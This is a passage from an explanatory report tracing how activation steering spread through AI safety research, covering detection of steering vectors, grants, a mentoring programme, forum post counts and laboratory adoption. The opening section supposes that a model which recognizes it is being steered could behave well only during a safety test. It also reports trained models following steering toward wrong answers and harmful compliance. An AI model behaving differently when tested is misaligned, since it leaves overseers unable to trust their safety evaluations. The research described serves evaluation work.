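Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on how far a vector moves the activation compared with its normal variation between prompts:

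SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the coefficient and Σ describes how activations vary from prompt to prompt. If they vary equally in all directions, SNR is the length of the push divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that v is two standard deviations long:

- At a coefficient of 0.5, the push is one standard deviation. Steered and unsteered activations overlap heavily, and a threshold halfway between their averages misclassifies about 31 percent of each.
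- At a coefficient of 2, the push is four standard deviations, and the threshold misclassifies only about 2 percent.

The results fitted this pattern. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, detection of steering was close to zero below a coefficient of 1 and above 90 percent at 2. A push strong enough to suppress a model's awareness of being tested may therefore also be strong enough for the model to notice.

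Noticing the vector didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions and compliance with harmful requests, the trained models responded that way more often than the originals. The training also made the models worse at general knowledge and maths. A model could still spoil a safety test without resisting the vector, by recognizing that it is being steered and choosing to behave well during the test. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that models will learn to recognize steering and push back, much as a person can recognize a drug's effects and try to resist them.

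The trained models learned to recognize particular directions rather than disturbances in general. When the researchers made vectors by ten other methods, the models noticed at least 67 percent of those with a cosine similarity to the training vectors above 0.6, and almost none of those below it. They ignored random noise of the same size 94 percent of the time. Testers could evade this kind of detector by making their vectors differently, unless the model had also trained on vectors made that way.

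## The people, money and institutions behind the spread

Anthropic subtracted test-awareness vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little over two years after the GPT-2-XL post. Some of the people involved in the early experiments had ties to Anthropic. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code for the GPT-2-XL experiments and later worked on Anthropic's May 2024 sparse autoencoder paper. Evan Hubinger already worked at Anthropic when he mentored Nina Panickssery in the summer of 2023. If the method spread mostly through ties like these, its spread was less decentralized than a long list of papers from different places suggests.

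### What the first experiments cost

The Long-Term Future Fund, the charity behind the GPT-2-XL work, publishes its grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list $115,411 for Alex Turner's team. The money went to five people and covered their stipends, travel and office space, which comes to about $23,000 each. It was less than 1 percent of what the fund recommended over those 16 months. Several related grants went to the same circle:

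| Decision | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | SERI MATS | $316,000 | An eight-week mentoring programme for new researchers |
| October 2022 | David Udell | $100,000 | A year's research with Turner's group |
| March 2023 | Turner and his team | $115,411 | The project that produced the steering post |
| April 2023 | Turner | $220,000 | A further year's research (approved, but still unpaid when the fund reported it) |
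| May 2023 to March 2024 | Lisa Thiergart and MacDiarmid | $40,000 | Turning the forum posts into papers |

Only the March 2023 grant and the last one paid specifically for the experiments and the papers, and they total $155,411. That sum doesn't cover all the labour. Gavin Leech, who joined Turner and colleagues for the paper, records a contribution of 190 hours, presumably his own, which is nearly five weeks of full-time work.

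The fund's managers saw the $40,000 grant as an experiment. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024) explains that the research was already finished and that outside writers would help rework it for an academic audience without taking much of the senior researchers' time. The managers also worried that better steering could make AI products more profitable and so speed up the development of more capable systems. Linchuan Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

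The fund didn't plan the growth of steering. Its database describes the March 2023 project as writing new motivations into a policy network, the kind of network that controlled the mouse in the maze, and doesn't mention language models. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's grants, had disagreed with the direction of Turner's research for most of his career and felt lukewarm about shard theory. He recommended the grant because Turner kept producing more insight than he expected. He saw steering as an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and wanted the field to try it thoroughly.

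Habryka also ran LessWrong, the forum where the results appeared, and the team thanked him there for his feedback. The same fund had given $200,000 to the founders of Manifold, the site where readers bet on Turner's predictions about steering. About 45 percent of the fund's own money in 2022 came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, where the fund's chair also worked. (The fund has distanced itself from the foundation since August 2023.)

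The same fund supported work on sparse autoencoders, which the big laboratories later scaled up. It gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 in October 2022 for a different project and later supported his work on autoencoders. It paid his collaborator Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Joseph Bloom, who later published free autoencoders for GPT-2-small, received $50,000 from the fund to study how a small game-playing transformer works. Zhang believes Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area.

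### A mentoring programme and what came out of it

MATS, which began as SERI MATS, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for a short project. When it started, junior researchers had few other ways to try the field, and many informal mentorships began with a cold email. Its mentors around the time of the 2022 grant included Hubinger and Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's sparse autoencoder paper. Turner has mentored there since the winter of 2023.

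A good part of the steering literature came out of the programme:

- **The GPT-2-XL experiments.** Turner calls the people who did them his MATS team, and Udell had been through the programme before he joined.
- **Contrastive activation addition (CAA).** This was Panickssery's summer project. Julian Schulz, who worked on the paper with Panickssery and colleagues, had earlier given the GPT-2-XL team feedback.
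- **Unsupervised steering vectors.** In early 2024 Andrew Mack, working with Turner, found vectors without choosing a behaviour first. He trained each one to change the model's later activations as much as possible, then read the output to see what it did.
- **The refusal paper.** Andy Arditi and others wrote it in 2024 under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.
- **The Assistant Axis.** Christina Lu held both a MATS and an Anthropic fellowship.

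Steering probably suited the programme because participants had only a few weeks to produce a result, and they could start experimenting almost at once without first training a sparse autoencoder. The persona vector work came out of a similar programme at Anthropic, whose fellows included Arditi, who had already led a well-known paper.

The mentors were a close group even outside the programme. The GPT-2-XL team thanked 19 people in its post for feedback and ideas, including Nanda, Gao and Chris Olah. These three went on to work on the sparse autoencoder programmes at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, so people at three of the largest AI companies knew about activation addition from the start.

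### Counting posts and papers

Forum members label posts by subject, and the label for this work dates from the first summer. Udell made the last edit to its description in August 2023. The dates on the label's page, LessWrong's *Activation Engineering*, as it stood on 17 June 2026, give these totals:

| Year | Posts with the label |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 21 |
| 2024 | 22 |
| 2025 | 13 |
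| 2026, to 17 June | 0 |

The number of posts rose only from 21 in 2023 to 22 in 2024, but the mix of authors changed more. In 2023, 14 posts came from Panickssery or from people on Turner's maze and GPT-2-XL projects, and two more came from Garrett Baker, who had run some tests for the GPT-2-XL team. In 2024, 16 posts had a single named author, each a different person. Authorship had spread from mostly one circle to many one-time contributors, although some of them may have come through the same training programmes.

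The fall after 2024 is harder to interpret, because members apply the label by hand. The refusal paper's forum post doesn't have it, and neither does any post from 2026, although AISI published its GLM-5 replication on the forum that year. Some of the decline must come from people forgetting to add the label. The rest may come from researchers publishing papers without an accompanying forum post.

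Academic papers already far outnumbered forum posts. In their 2025 survey, Wehner and colleagues noted over 100 papers on representation engineering within a single year, compared with the 22 labelled forum posts of 2024. Their definition of the field includes lie detectors and some fine-tuning as well as steering, so a count of steering papers alone would be lower. Turner estimated that his own work had inspired "dozens" of papers in 2023 and 2024.

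People outside the circle also posted their work on the forum. Kenneth Li announced the Harvard group's inference-time intervention there in June 2023, and Bruce W. Lee announced conditional activation steering there in September 2024. A member called j_we, evidently Jan Wehner, posted an introduction to representation engineering about seven months before the survey. Critics of the method used the forum too. A member called chanind, who posted a small tool for locating a model's layers in February 2024, appears to be David Chanin, a co-author of the University College London study that found steering moved answers to many questions the wrong way.

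### Models and code that somebody else paid for

Nearly every experiment outside a large company used a model that a company had trained and released for free, such as GPT-2-XL, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Training any recent one of these cost far more than the fund's grants, so a history that counts only grants leaves out most of the money. But the companies released these models for their own reasons, and a student could download Llama and build a steering vector without anyone's permission or agreement.

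Shared code had a similar effect. Soon after the GPT-2-XL post, one reader got the method running on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA in a browser notebook. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector worked on that model, but the vector meant to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not. The reader then found that Ulisse Mini, a member of the team behind the post, had already published a better version. Zou and colleagues' code went into repeng, and repeng's files went into llama.cpp, in each case without further work from the group that had produced them.

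### From the forum into the laboratories

Turner, the person most closely associated with activation addition, joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in November 2023. He tried to improve Gemini with steering there, but failed. He says he worked on steering from January 2023 to November 2024.

His next project, consistency training, kept some of the same elements. It teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about what the user believes. In one version, training pushes the activations for the prompt with the cue towards those for the clean prompt. A contrast pair would measure the difference between those activations, but this training changes the model's weights to reduce it.

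Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a Pentagon contract, a dispute unrelated to steering. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes months of trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent the company's chief executive 25 pages of alternative contract terms, and resigned after Google signed anyway. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the same reason. Turner still mentors at MATS, now as an independent researcher alongside Alex Cloud of Anthropic. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, he currently works on training fixed properties into a model's behaviour.

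Anthropic ended up with more of the researchers and used steering more. MacDiarmid and Cunningham both appear on its 2024 paper, Panickssery went to work there, and Arditi and Lu came through its fellowship. Steering recurs in the company's public work over the same period, including Golden Gate Claude, persona vectors and the system cards. The hires don't fully explain this, because Anthropic had its own sparse autoencoders, and a team testing what their features did would have steered with them regardless of who joined. The vectors it made from single pairs of prompts seem to come more directly from the 2023 work.

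Charities had funded research into the inner workings of neural networks when few others would. By the spring of 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund had decided to be stricter with grants for this research because other funders and employers had taken an interest.

### Who gets the credit

Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vectors" in 2022, as Turner acknowledges, but he claims to have popularized the vectors as a way to control a model with few resources. MATS credits the GPT-2-XL post with opening up a new way to do this and calls the result "a small research subfield of its own".

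The refusal paper, which came after the first work on steering vectors, reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations strongly influences whether the model refuses a request. Nanda says it is the most cited MATS paper he has supervised, with more than 400 citations, and that he often meets people who wrongly think it introduced steering vectors. For a time, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them into the field. He believes it inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, and hobbyists have published thousands of models that use an adaptation of its method.

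Nanda hadn't expected the paper to spread. The project was meant to explain how a model decides to refuse, and Arditi came up with the published result as a fallback, using partial findings. Nanda didn't think the paper was a big deal because he already assumed that most concepts correspond to a single direction. He thinks it spread because it had a striking application that was easy to reproduce, and because the underlying idea was new to many readers, who credited the paper where they first saw it.

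This makes citations a poor guide to how the method spread. A researcher who learned steering from the refusal paper may cite nothing from 2023, so their work will look unconnected to Turner's circle even though it descends from the same mentoring programme. Other citations are missed for clerical reasons, such as the CAA paper's two surnames and the changing title of the forum team's paper. A citation also doesn't prove influence, as the Harvard group's reference to the GPT-2-XL post shows.

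### A small funded network, or uncoordinated diffusion?

The evidence that activation steering spread through a network of connected people is strongest for 2023. One charity paid the five people who wrote the GPT-2-XL post, helped to fund the programme that some of them came from, and paid again to turn their posts into papers. The official who recommended the grant ran the website where the results appeared. The same few people wrote most of that year's labelled posts, and Turner was last author on CAA, the best-known improvement on their method. Two papers with different author lists would therefore have looked like independent adoptions, although they came from one group that had grown.

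Nobody managed the network, though. Turner's team posted a list of open problems and set up a Slack server, but there was little other coordination. Nobody assigned the problems or told anyone to stop. The several names for the same operation are further evidence of this, since a manager would have chosen one.

Some adopters have no known link to the network. Researchers at Uber and the Allen Institute were steering GPT-2 before the forum team existed. The work on search engines, music and code models served purposes outside the Long-Term Future Fund's interests. The user who asked llama.cpp's developers to add steering had found it through a hobby project. Vogel's case is less clear. Vogel's repeng used code from a group led from the Center for AI Safety, which shares the fund's concerns about AI, but Vogel's interests lay mostly outside safety.

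Turner had moved on from activation steering after November 2024, and labelled forum posts fell by about 40 percent the following year. If the spread had depended on his circle, work elsewhere should have declined too. Instead, the two years after he left brought AxBench, new training methods for steering vectors, a modified vLLM and studies from Switzerland, Denmark and South Korea. This is a rough test, and it doesn't fully rule out dependence on his circle, because the Anthropic fellows' work on persona vectors came from the same network and several of the later studies build on it.

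The network matters most for safety testing. The system cards are the best evidence that a developer uses steering in its own reports, but they come from Anthropic, which employed several of the method's early researchers. They are therefore weaker evidence of independent adoption than the fiction writers' vector files, even though the use they document is far more serious. AISI's replication on GLM-5 is a better sign that the practice can move between institutions, although AISI took it up while checking Anthropic's method.
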